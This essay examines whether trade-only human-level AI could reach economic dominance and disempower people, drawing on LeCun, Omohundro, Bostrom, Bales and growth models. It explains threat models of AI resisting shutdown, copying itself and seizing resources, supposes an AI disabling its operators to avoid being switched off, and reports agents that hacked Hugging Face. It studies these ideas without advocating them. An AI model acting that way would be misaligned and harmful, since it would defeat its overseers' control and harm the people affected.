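# Do human-level AI systems need ambition to reshape the world, or would trade be enough?

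## What exactly is in dispute?

A human-level AI system can do roughly what a skilled person can, though people may copy it and it may run faster than a person thinks. Many people expect such systems to be harmless as long as nobody gives them a will to dominate. Others answer that a capable system needs no such will, because almost any goal gives it reason to gather power. Both sides mostly have in mind a machine that either seizes control or doesn't. But a large population of AI systems could also work, trade and reinvest its earnings without breaking any laws or wishing to rule anyone, and it is much less clear what would happen to people then.

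The best-known defender of the reassuring view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and later served as Meta's chief AI scientist. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he called it a fallacy that an intelligent system must want control, and said that "the desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence at all". Humans have that desire, he argued, because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues more fully that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems went through no such selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goal people set. Someone could deliberately build in a drive to dominate, but LeCun told TIME that this would be stupid and that "nobody would buy it anyway".

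LeCun's position has not changed since. On 1 October 2026 Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported his reaction to a July incident in which agents run by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. In Seoul on 12 October, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI conquest of the world science fiction and said that progress is too gradual for a super-AI to appear suddenly and rule.

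He is confident partly because he believes language models cannot lead to human-like intelligence, as quoted in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). But he does expect machines to match humans in every domain some day. Even then, he says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, "we will still be their boss". So he can accept that human-level AI will arrive and still see no danger of takeover.

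But his remark about the OpenAI agents is awkward for the simple form of his view. If the agents did only what people asked, then systems with no will to dominate broke into a company.

### Why a harmless goal might not be enough

The standard argument that AI would be dangerous starts from the means a system would use to reach its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argues that a system with harmless goals can still do harm, and gives the example of a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It can't win games while switched off, more computing power would improve its play, and a copy could keep playing if the original were destroyed. The goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid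 harming others. Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in general form with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so even a brilliant system could have a trivial aim. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book on superintelligence, compares this to drivers with different destinations who all have to stop for fuel. Aims that look compatible can therefore conflict. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), imagines one person who wants all things to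 be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people come into conflict when there is too little energy for both projects.

LeCun and Bostrom agree that intelligence supplies no goal of its own. They disagree about what follows from having a goal, and the point about evolution does little to settle that. A reply to LeCun on the forum LessWrong, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, observes that even among animals, dominant behaviour is often a means to an end, such as getting the largest share of the food.

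LeCun's better answer is engineering. The Decoder reports that he proposes "objective-driven AI", which would be hardwired to pursue only the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails such as subservience to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules like not running people over. This is an attempt at the counteracting that Omohundro asked for, so the disagreement becomes one about how hard that is to do.

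Bostrom's thesis is also weaker than its reputation suggests. He wrote that many agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to question how much the thesis supports. Even if an agent has a reason to get resources, that doesn't determine how it will get them. Bostrom himself gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. An AI system in the same position might also file its taxes and buy the electricity it needs.

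### AI systems that only do business

Grace describes how a world full of such systems might look if the standard case fails. Some try to make money in the stock market, some make films, and one tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but they show no desire to remake the universe for their task, because nobody designed them to.

Suppose she is right about each individual system. Each follows a trade-only strategy, getting what it wants only by lawful, voluntary exchange and by reinvesting the proceeds. It sells its work, pays for chips and power, and puts the surplus into more capacity. The combined effect of a very large number of these systems is still an open question.

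Ambition is an open-ended desire for more resources, influence or achievement. A takeover goal is a plan or desire to seize control from humans by force, fraud or other unlawful means. A supermarket chain that wants a shop in every town, and pays its rent, suppliers and taxes, has ambition but no takeover goal. An AI system could also have a takeover goal without ambition. It might want only to finish one modest job, but decide to disable its operators because it concludes that they are about to switch it off. Removing ambition therefore removes one motive for takeover but leaves others.

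The ambition can also belong to an AI system's owners rather than to the system. An AI system that keeps traffic moving in one city has a satiable aim, meaning that past some point, more resources, such as data centres, don't help. If such systems still expand year after year, someone is reinvesting the profits, most obviously the shareholders who own them. The trade-only supposition therefore includes growth even when no AI system has any ambition.

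TIME's interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if a human with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. "My good AI against your bad AI," LeCun answered, comparing the good ones to police and armies. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is far more worried but describes the danger in similar terms. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he warns of intelligence in the service of really bad goals, whether those goals are held by humans or by the AI itself. An ordinary shareholder who wants a return of eight per cent fits neither man's description and is committing no crime for a good AI to stop.

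### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about this scenario tend to slide between three claims:

- The dominance claim: trade alone can bring AI systems economic dominance, meaning that they earn or own most of the world's income or capital.
- The disempowerment claim: economic dominance reached by trade can lead to disempowerment, humans' loss of the ability to steer what happens to them, whether or not anyone intended it.
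- The peace claim: a trade-only strategy would stay peaceful as the AI systems grew stronger and the people around them reacted.

An economist could accept the dominance claim and reject the disempowerment claim. She might expect AI systems to earn nine-tenths of the world's income but think that humans would still run their own affairs, because they would keep the vote, the courts and the power to tax.

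Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* gives the economist some support. It concerns AI systems that actively seize power, which is a different case, but it argues that a gain in power for AI does not by itself show a loss for humans. A basketball coach has power over the team, deciding who trains how and who plays where, but does not disempower the players if they consent and benefit. Bales distinguishes three ways humans could lose out: domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties) and disenfranchisement (the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes). A comfortable pensioner in an economy that AI systems run could escape incapacitation and still be disenfranchised, so the economist has to say which of the three she is ruling out. Bales finds that the most radical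 forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and he calls the case for expecting that much power speculative.

A diplomat might accept that economic dominance would disempower humans and reject the peace claim for that reason. He would expect governments to notice that they are losing control and cut the power to the data centres while they still can, and the AI systems to defend themselves.

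His worry can be put in terms of bargaining theory, where each side has a disagreement point, which is what it would be left with if bargaining failed. For the AI systems, this depends on their independence, the degree to which they can keep producing without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. While their independence is low, a breakdown leaves them without spare parts and electricity, so trade looks attractive. As their independence grows, they lose less from a breakdown. This creates a commitment problem, because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Even if the AI systems are sincere, humans who doubt the promise have a motive for preventive action, which is an attack, embargo, seizure or shutdown meant to stop another party before it grows stronger.

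Finally, believing that AI systems will be peaceful does not commit anyone to a view about how much AI will grow. An engineer might trust AI systems to honour every contract forever and still reject the dominance claim, because mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build and he expects AI to remain a medium-sized industry.

### Why a stronger party still trades

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why AI systems that are better than people at everything would still trade with them. People have a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less to produce it than the AI systems would.

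Suppose an AI system with a robot body can write 20 reports or make 4 repairs in a day, while a human can write 2 reports or make 2 repairs. The AI writes reports ten times as fast as the human and makes repairs twice as fast. But the AI gives up 5 reports for each repair it makes, and the human gives up only 1, so the human has the comparative advantage in repairs.

If the two work separately and each splits the day evenly between reports and repairs, the AI ends up with 10 reports and 2 repairs, and the human with 1 of each. If they trade instead, the human spends the whole day on repairs and makes 2, while the AI makes 1 repair in a quarter of its day and writes 15 reports in the rest. The human then sells the AI one repair for 3 reports.

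| | Reports | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI, working alone | 10 | 2 |
| AI, after trading | 12 | 2 |
| Human, working alone | 1 | 1 |
| Human, after trading | 3 | 1 |

Each side has 2 more reports than before and the same number of repairs. Both would be better off at any exchange rate between 1 and 5 reports per repair.

This result is valid and gives the trade-only scenario much of its plausibility, but it doesn't rule out economic dominance by AI systems. If a hundred such systems could trade with the one human, the human would still gain, and might even get more reports per repair. But no AI would give more than 5 reports for a repair, because it could make the repair itself in the time it takes to write 5 reports. The human's day of work would then be worth at most 10 reports, compared with 2,000 for the AI systems together. The example also assumes that each side keeps what it makes.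 An AI system strong enough to take the repairs without giving anything in return would not be limited to choosing between trade and working alone.

### What "human-level" leaves open

LeCun uses "human-level AI" to mean systems that have all human capabilities and are perhaps better in some domains. Even by that modest definition, a population of such systems would not resemble a population of people.

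AI systems differ from human workers in that they can be copied. A new surgeon or lawyer takes decades to raise and train, while a second copy of an AI system needs only hardware to run on. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that the computers used to train one such system could then run a very large number of copies. Bostrom adds that software agents might swap memories and download skills, so a population of them could work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. That makes it unclear how to count them. This matters for trade because a million competing sellers would set very different prices from a million copies with one shared aim.

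Speed is the other difference. A person in full-time work puts in about 2,000 hours a year. A system no smarter than that person, running around the clock at ten times human speed, does 87,600 hours of human work a year, about as much as 44 people.

A common objection to focusing on human-level AI is that AI would not stay at that level for long. Human intelligence is the level that evolution happened to reach, and there is no obvious reason machines would stop there. Omohundro lists self-improvement among the drives he attributes to AI systems. Bales describes two feedback loops that need no such drive: AI tools help people develop better AI tools, and profitable AI attracts more money for research. He also notes that diminishing returns could weaken both loops, and LeCun's gradualism also suggests slower progress. Nobody knows how long the human-level stage would last, and it could well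 be short.

The objection is a bigger problem for the peace claim than for the dominance claim. Stronger systems would presumably earn more, so anyone who finds economic dominance plausible at human level should find it at least as plausible above that level. But if AI systems keep to trade because they cannot run the mines and power stations without people, further progress could remove their reason for doing so.

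## How fast could AI workers outgrow the human economy by trade?

The dominance claim rests on how quickly AI workers can be added, since each new one requires only hardware, while raising a human worker takes decades. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a single AI system can therefore run on all existing hardware.

AI workers could buy hardware with what they earn, so their population could grow through trade alone. More efficient software would also add workers, because the same chips could run more copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, compares these gains to population growth. A more capable system can take on more kinds of task, but in that model it doesn't increase the number of workers.

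### How many workers could the hardware run?

Holden Karnofsky's argument about the computers left over from training comes from an estimate he made in 2022. He started from Ajeya Cotra's report, which used comparisons with the human brain to guess how much computing a human-level system would need. He supposed that the first system able to do whatever a person can do from a computer would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

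Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of work. So the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number Karnofsky compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thought this was only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. Karnofsky assumed a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her full estimate reduces the number to about 30 million. His calculation also assumes that hardware is available to run the copies. When a reader objected that a company might spend nearly its whole budget on training and have little left to run copies, he replied that a system that had proved transformative would probably attract at least as much money again.

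Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated around 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would. It typically used between 100,000 and a million on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, over an eight-hour day, 19 trillion tokens amount to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimate, combined the two methods and arrived at 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

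The estimate of 7 million AI workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Epoch AI also judged that 7 million would be too few to cause explosive growth even if they could replace people completely, because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. Applying Karnofsky's running cost to the same hardware would give about 1.2 million workers.

Forecasts for later years go much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computers. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such estimates, derives a range of 30 million to 3 trillion from researcher Tom Davidson's work. However, the first human-level systems might have to think at great length to match an expert, in which case each would use more hardware and fewer could run.

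### What compounding does to a small share

Suppose that AI systems produce 1% of the world's output, that their output doubles every year, and that the other 99% grows by 3% a year. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94. The AI sector has half of the total when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(2/1.03) years, or just under seven. Slower growth changes the answer a great deal:

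| AI sector's growth per year | Years to reach half of output | Years to reach nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 30% | 20 | 29 |
| 20% | 30 | 44 |
| 10% | 70 | 103 |
| 5% | 239 | 353 |

The starting share matters much less. If a sector doubles every year, starting at 0.1% of the economy means it reaches half only about three and a half years later than if it had started at 1%.

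Seven years of doubling is a demanding assumption, though. The sector would end up 128 times its original size, and the world economy would grow by 37% in the seventh year. That counts as explosive growth. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, leading reports define the term as growth of 30% a year, enough to double the world economy every two to three years.

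AI systems could also gain share without explosive growth in the overall economy, by taking over work that people do now. If total output grew by only 3% a year while the AI sector doubled annually, human producers' output would shrink and the AI sector would pass half of the total in about six years. So even if explosive growth is impossible, that alone doesn't refute the dominance claim.

But AI systems that win work by undercutting people earn less for it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 would charge $1–10 for debugging that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50–100. If AI did all such work at those prices, it would collect at most a fifth of what engineers earn for it now, unless customers bought much more of it. An AI sector could therefore do most of the world's work well before it earned most of the world's income.

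### Growth when machines can do every job

In an ordinary economy, the supply of labour limits how fast capital can usefully grow, because another lathe adds little when nobody is free to work it. If machines can do every job, including making more machines, that limit disappears.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives an early model of growth with AI workers. In the model, computers at first raise human wages by making people more productive, and later lower wages as they take over most jobs. With Hanson's parameters, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%.

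Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, set out the mechanism more fully (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform all human tasks). Once capital can replace labour everywhere, output is A(K + L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. Labour soon becomes negligible beside capital, so output grows as fast as capital does. In the long run that rate is

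(A − ρ − δ) / η

Here δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how reluctant people are to consume less now so that they can consume more later. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, δ at 0.1, ρ at 0.04 and η at 2, which gives growth of 18% a year. Their business-as-usual scenario, in which some tasks always remain for people, gives about 2%.

With these values, 18% annual growth requires people to reinvest 56% of output, far more than most countries do today. If they reinvested a quarter, the same economy would grow by 2.5% a year, and if they reinvested everything, it would grow by 40%. In the trade-only scenario, human households have to consume some of their income, while AI systems that wanted nothing beyond their work could reinvest everything left after upkeep. If the law let AI systems own capital and they started with 1% of it, they would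 own half within 20 to 30 years, assuming people's capital kept growing by 18% a year.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a different way. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as the arts, which need not. Once computers can do every kind of work, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, and output grows at the same rate as computing resources. If AI also does the science, the growth rate rises to g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing resources and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If g is 20% and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. Growth would stay exponential, and Restrepo finds no singularity, in which output would become infinite in a finite time.

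Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, takes the growth of computing resources as given. In his model, the economy would grow as fast as its computing resources, but the model can't show how fast anyone could build them. Growiec and Prettner put the pace at 20–30% a year, the historical rate of Moore's law. They mention energy supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation as possible obstacles, but assume that these won't hold growth back.

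Growth depends a lot on whether any input is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add such an input to their model, such as minerals, the fully automated economy eventually stops growing unless technology improves. When they automate research too, growth can take off again.

### The dispute over weak links

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects published forecasts ranging from about 0.12% of growth a year to the 30% or more that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by the end of the decade. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case with GDP 32% higher by 2030. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the output paths in this literature "radically assumption-sensitive", which seems fair.

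People who expect explosive growth start from the observation, explained in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, that doubling all the inputs to production should double output, since one could set up a second copy of every factory and office. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so if the extra workers also come up with new ideas, output more than doubles, and the extra output pays for still more workers. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* adds that projections based on past technologies leave out the possibility that AI will be more like the Industrial Revolution than like broadband.

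Sceptics answer that production is a chain of interdependent tasks, and that the slowest tasks, or weak links, set the pace. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

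Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that more of one task is a poor replacement for less of another. Under this assumption, if AI makes unlimited a set of tasks that used to account for a share s of spending, and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output rises by about 2% if the tasks made up 2% of spending, doubles if they made up half, and rises tenfold if they made up 90%. It can grow without limit only when s reaches 100%. People moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones would raise these figures, but most of the gain would still come when the last tasks are automated.

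Under the same assumption, as the supply of automated tasks grows without limit, their price falls so far that their share of total income approaches zero. A workforce of AI systems confined to these tasks could therefore be enormous and still earn very little.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build weak links into a model based on US growth, in a draft whose numbers they call preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that their figures put output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by then, largely because they expect automation to come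 sooner.

The two sides differ less in theory than in their forecasts. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth would accelerate once AI had automated the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides disagree mostly about which tasks will be automated last and how long that will take.

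Physical work may be one bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model and finds that human labour persists, even with unlimited computing, if machines can never do some essential physical task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the bottleneck is checking. If AI does 99% of the work and people must verify the results, the remaining 1% limits total output. The law can also keep people in jobs that machines could do. *GATE* (2025), a growth model that includes several bottlenecks, leaves out rules that might reserve the work of lawyers and judges for humans.

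Even in research, a shortage of computing might limit what AI workers can add, because researchers need computers for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing. They found that it can under one version of their model, but that research needs more of both under the other.

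The weak-links argument is strongest against forecasts of a boom from today's AI. A population of human-level systems would by definition remove most of the mental weak links, which weakens the argument. Physical and legal weak links might remain, particularly if the systems had no robot bodies.

### Chips, electricity and customers

AI workers need hardware to run on, even if they can perfectly replace human labour. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect physical capital, such as computers and robots, to be the slowest-growing input once AI can do all essential work.

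Electricity may be the first serious limit. Using code from Epoch AI, *Counting AGIs* projected that the amount of computation in the largest possible training run would quadruple each year until 2029. The projected growth falls to about 60% a year after 2030, when power becomes the constraint, and later to about 40%. That is still fast, but the compounding table shows how many years such a slowdown could add.

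A rough calculation suggests why electricity matters so much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20 million would need 14 gigawatts before cooling. Seven doublings would take that to about 1,800 gigawatts, roughly half the world's current average electricity generation. More efficient chips and software would lower the figure, perhaps by a lot. Construction time makes the problem worse, but most growth models leave it out and have new capital start work as soon as someone pays for it. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* notes that most forecasts start from planned data centres, chip sales or training runs, rather than from the power that a huge AI workforce would use.

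AI systems also need customers, but these can include other AI systems and their owners. People can read only so many reports, and producing many more would lower the price. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, more than half of output goes into building more capital, so the biggest market is for chips, robots and power stations. Growth can continue long after consumers have bought all they want, as long as somebody keeps choosing to reinvest.

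### How large is the AI sector now?

Measured in money, AI is still small. Epoch AI describes spending on AI infrastructure of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, less than 1% of world output. This is what companies spend on AI, not what they earn from it. OpenAI's spending on computing slightly more than doubled, from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Much of the money for the build-out has come from investors and from the older businesses of large technology companies, so the loop in which AI earnings buy more AI hardware is only partly in place.

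The sector looks larger when measured in potential workers. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about 15 workers per chip. If that held for all 20 million chips, they could do the work of nearly 300 million people on tasks GPT-5 can do. Milkweed's *Compute as People* works from prices instead and finds that an hour on one H100 buys about two hours of expert labour. At that rate, 20 million chips would match 40 million people working around the clock, or 120 million working eight-hour days. For comparison, Milkweed counts roughly a billion human knowledge workers. Both estimates of AI labour are upper limits because they assume every chip is used only for this work.

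Agents in use today still often need human help. Tunguz, an investor who writes about OpenAI's use of agents in its own research, describes researchers keeping four agents running around the clock. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and he estimates that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing produced only three times the work-hours. If returns stayed that low, buying more hardware would expand an AI economy slowly.

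When an AI agent finishes a job, the customer pays the company that runs it, and the company's managers and shareholders decide whether to buy chips or pay a dividend. The AI sector could produce half of the world's output while the AI systems owned nothing. They would have wealth only if the law let them hold property, or if their owners left them in control of the proceeds. Other people might hardly notice whether the AI systems or their owners kept the income. Growiec and colleagues treat income kept by an autonomous AI like income paid to a foreign owner, because neither reaches the local population.

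## What would humans still earn and own?

Most people live on wages, so a large AI sector would affect them first through their pay. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that comparative advantage could keep pay high even if AI became better than people at every task.

Many readers took Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to promise good jobs however good AI became. When he reposted it about two years later, he clarified that good jobs are possible as long as something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. His main candidate is computing power, which AI needs and human work doesn't. The world has only so much of it at any moment, and computing power used for one job can't be used for another at the same time.

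He gives the example of a medical appointment. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor produces $200, but the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000, and the human doctor has to find other work, probably worth less than $200. So the human keeps the appointment despite producing a fifth as much value in it as the AI would. She might even be paid more than now, because people in a much richer society would readily spend $2,000 on a doctor.

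### When builders can add more computing

The argument depends on computing staying scarce. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping is worth $50 to a customer, and the computing needed to do it could earn $1,000 designing drugs. Nobody would use that computing for bookkeeping, so a person keeps the work and can charge up to $50.

Now suppose builders can add the same amount of computing for $2, including electricity. They add it for drug design first and keep adding more as long as any job pays more than $2. Eventually they add it for bookkeeping, and competition pushes the price of bookkeeping down to about $2. A person can still do the work, but only for about $2 an hour.

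Comparative advantage holds in both cases. It determines which work people do but sets no minimum for what the work pays. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy enough food.

When readers told Smith that computing would become extremely cheap, he replied that no amount of it would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the value of computing in its best use keeps rising. His answer is good if supply can't keep up with demand. But if builders add capacity whenever it earns more than it costs, the price of computing keeps returning towards the cost of building it, however rich society becomes. Wages therefore depend less on how much computing exists than on how cheaply and quickly people can add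 more.

Smith expects adding more computing to stay hard, citing Rock's law that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a more expensive factory can still make computing cheaper if it produces enough. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $2 in about two and a half years. However, the measurements come from benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and few jobs consist of those. If part of the fall comes from software that needs less computing, the same amount of computing can also do more drug design, so the shortage may continue.

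The shortage looks real in the near term. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. The first range is far below the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. Smith's argument could hold for some years and then fail as supply catches up.

### What the replaced work is worth

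Restrepo derives the same ceiling for a whole economy. In his long-run model, AI can do all work given enough computing, and the wage for a skill approaches

A × C

Here A is what one unit of computing adds to output, and C is the amount of computing needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work that people with that skill do. A person's work is worth as much as the computing it saves. In some supplementary work, such as the arts, people may still fill whole occupations, but they earn less than A × C there, because automating the job would be worthwhile if they earned more.

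Restrepo explains why AI wouldn't permanently specialise in some kinds of essential work and leave the rest to people. The supply of human labour is fixed while computing grows, so the work left to people would fall further behind. To keep the economy growing, AI has to do that work too, and the cost of using AI then sets the price of the work. The limit of 5 reports per repair in the earlier example arose in the same way.

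The obvious exception is work that people want done by a human. *On comparative advantage and AGI* lists entertainment, professional sport and companionship, but adds that no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. In his model, AI can make up for a missing human touch by using more computing. That seems right for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but wrong for a chess championship, which people watch because the players are human.

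People may also keep earning money from physical work for a while. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computing than mathematics or logic. If so, replacing plumbers would take a lot of computing, and they might keep a meaningful share of income for a long time.

Restrepo finds that labour's share of total income tends to zero, and his figures help to estimate how fast. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, 4 billion workers would equal 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing at about 10²² operations a second in 2025. If AI could do every job, labour could earn at most half of all income after 12 doublings of that computing, and at most 1% after 19. The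 higher estimate for the brain would add about seven doublings to each figure.

But a small share can still be a good wage. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce resources. He imagines some workers leaving to set up a zone without AI, where they produce things for one another as before. Since they could always do that, a competitive economy has to pay workers as a group at least as much as they would earn in the zone. The bookkeeper's $2 might then buy as much as her $50 used to, because AI would have made most goods much cheaper.

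This result covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If computing is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually and pay adjusts at a similar pace. If computing is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, pay can drop abruptly once AI can do the last task in an occupation. Korinek and Suh find that wages could surge and then collapse even before AI can do everything. Smith recommends their model as a formal treatment of his ideas, and concludes from it that people would lose the premium they now earn for scarce skills but would never become obsolete.

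### Land, energy and food

A zone without AI would need farmland and electricity, and Restrepo concedes that his wage guarantee fails if AI companies are bidding for the same resources. Smith makes a similar concession about his own argument. He writes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because people found more profitable uses for the urban land and human effort that horses required. People and AI would compete for energy. If companies can turn more energy into more computing, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

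Barnett puts the problem in terms of a standard production function, in which output is

A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

with L for labour, K for capital, W for land and A for the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. But nobody can double the land.

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while technology stays the same. Output rises about 500-fold. The wage for an hour's work falls by half, because each worker has much less land to work with. Rent on land rises 500-fold, so an hour's wage now rents only a thousandth as much land as before. If better technology doubled A, it could restore the wage, but it would also double rents, so an hour's wage would still rent only a thousandth as much land as it did originally.

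In an economy without AI, wages that are too low to live on eventually recover, because the workforce shrinks and labour becomes scarce. If AI systems can fill every vacancy, labour no longer becomes scarce, and wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett expects that cost to drop below the cost of keeping a person alive. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

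He is confident about the long run because technology has limits. Even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the meantime, he thinks faster innovation could plausibly keep wages rising for many years. The limit he describes may be too distant to matter much to anyone now alive, and his 1 in 3 estimate depends more on whether factories, roads and railways lag behind a sudden increase in AI workers.

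Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved, by taxing the owners of AI or restricting its use of resources. In the repost, he favours some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres can take. However, one of his own examples suggests that governments may not always step in. Historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s, when buyers far away could outbid the local population. India was then under British rule, and the people who went hungry had little influence over the government that could have stopped it.

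Rising rents are also income for landowners, so a farmer who leases her fields to a data centre can afford bread that is too expensive for a tenant with only a wage. Restrepo argues more generally that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise even if wages fell. A person's prospects would therefore depend mostly on what she owned.

### Who would own the machines?

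Growiec and colleagues track the share of physical capital, such as chips, robots and buildings, that outsiders own, and the share of AI services that outsiders own. Outsiders are anyone outside the population whose income is being studied, and might be foreign shareholders or AI systems. If outsiders own 30% of the physical capital, they get $30 of every $100 it earns and the local population keeps $70 before tax.

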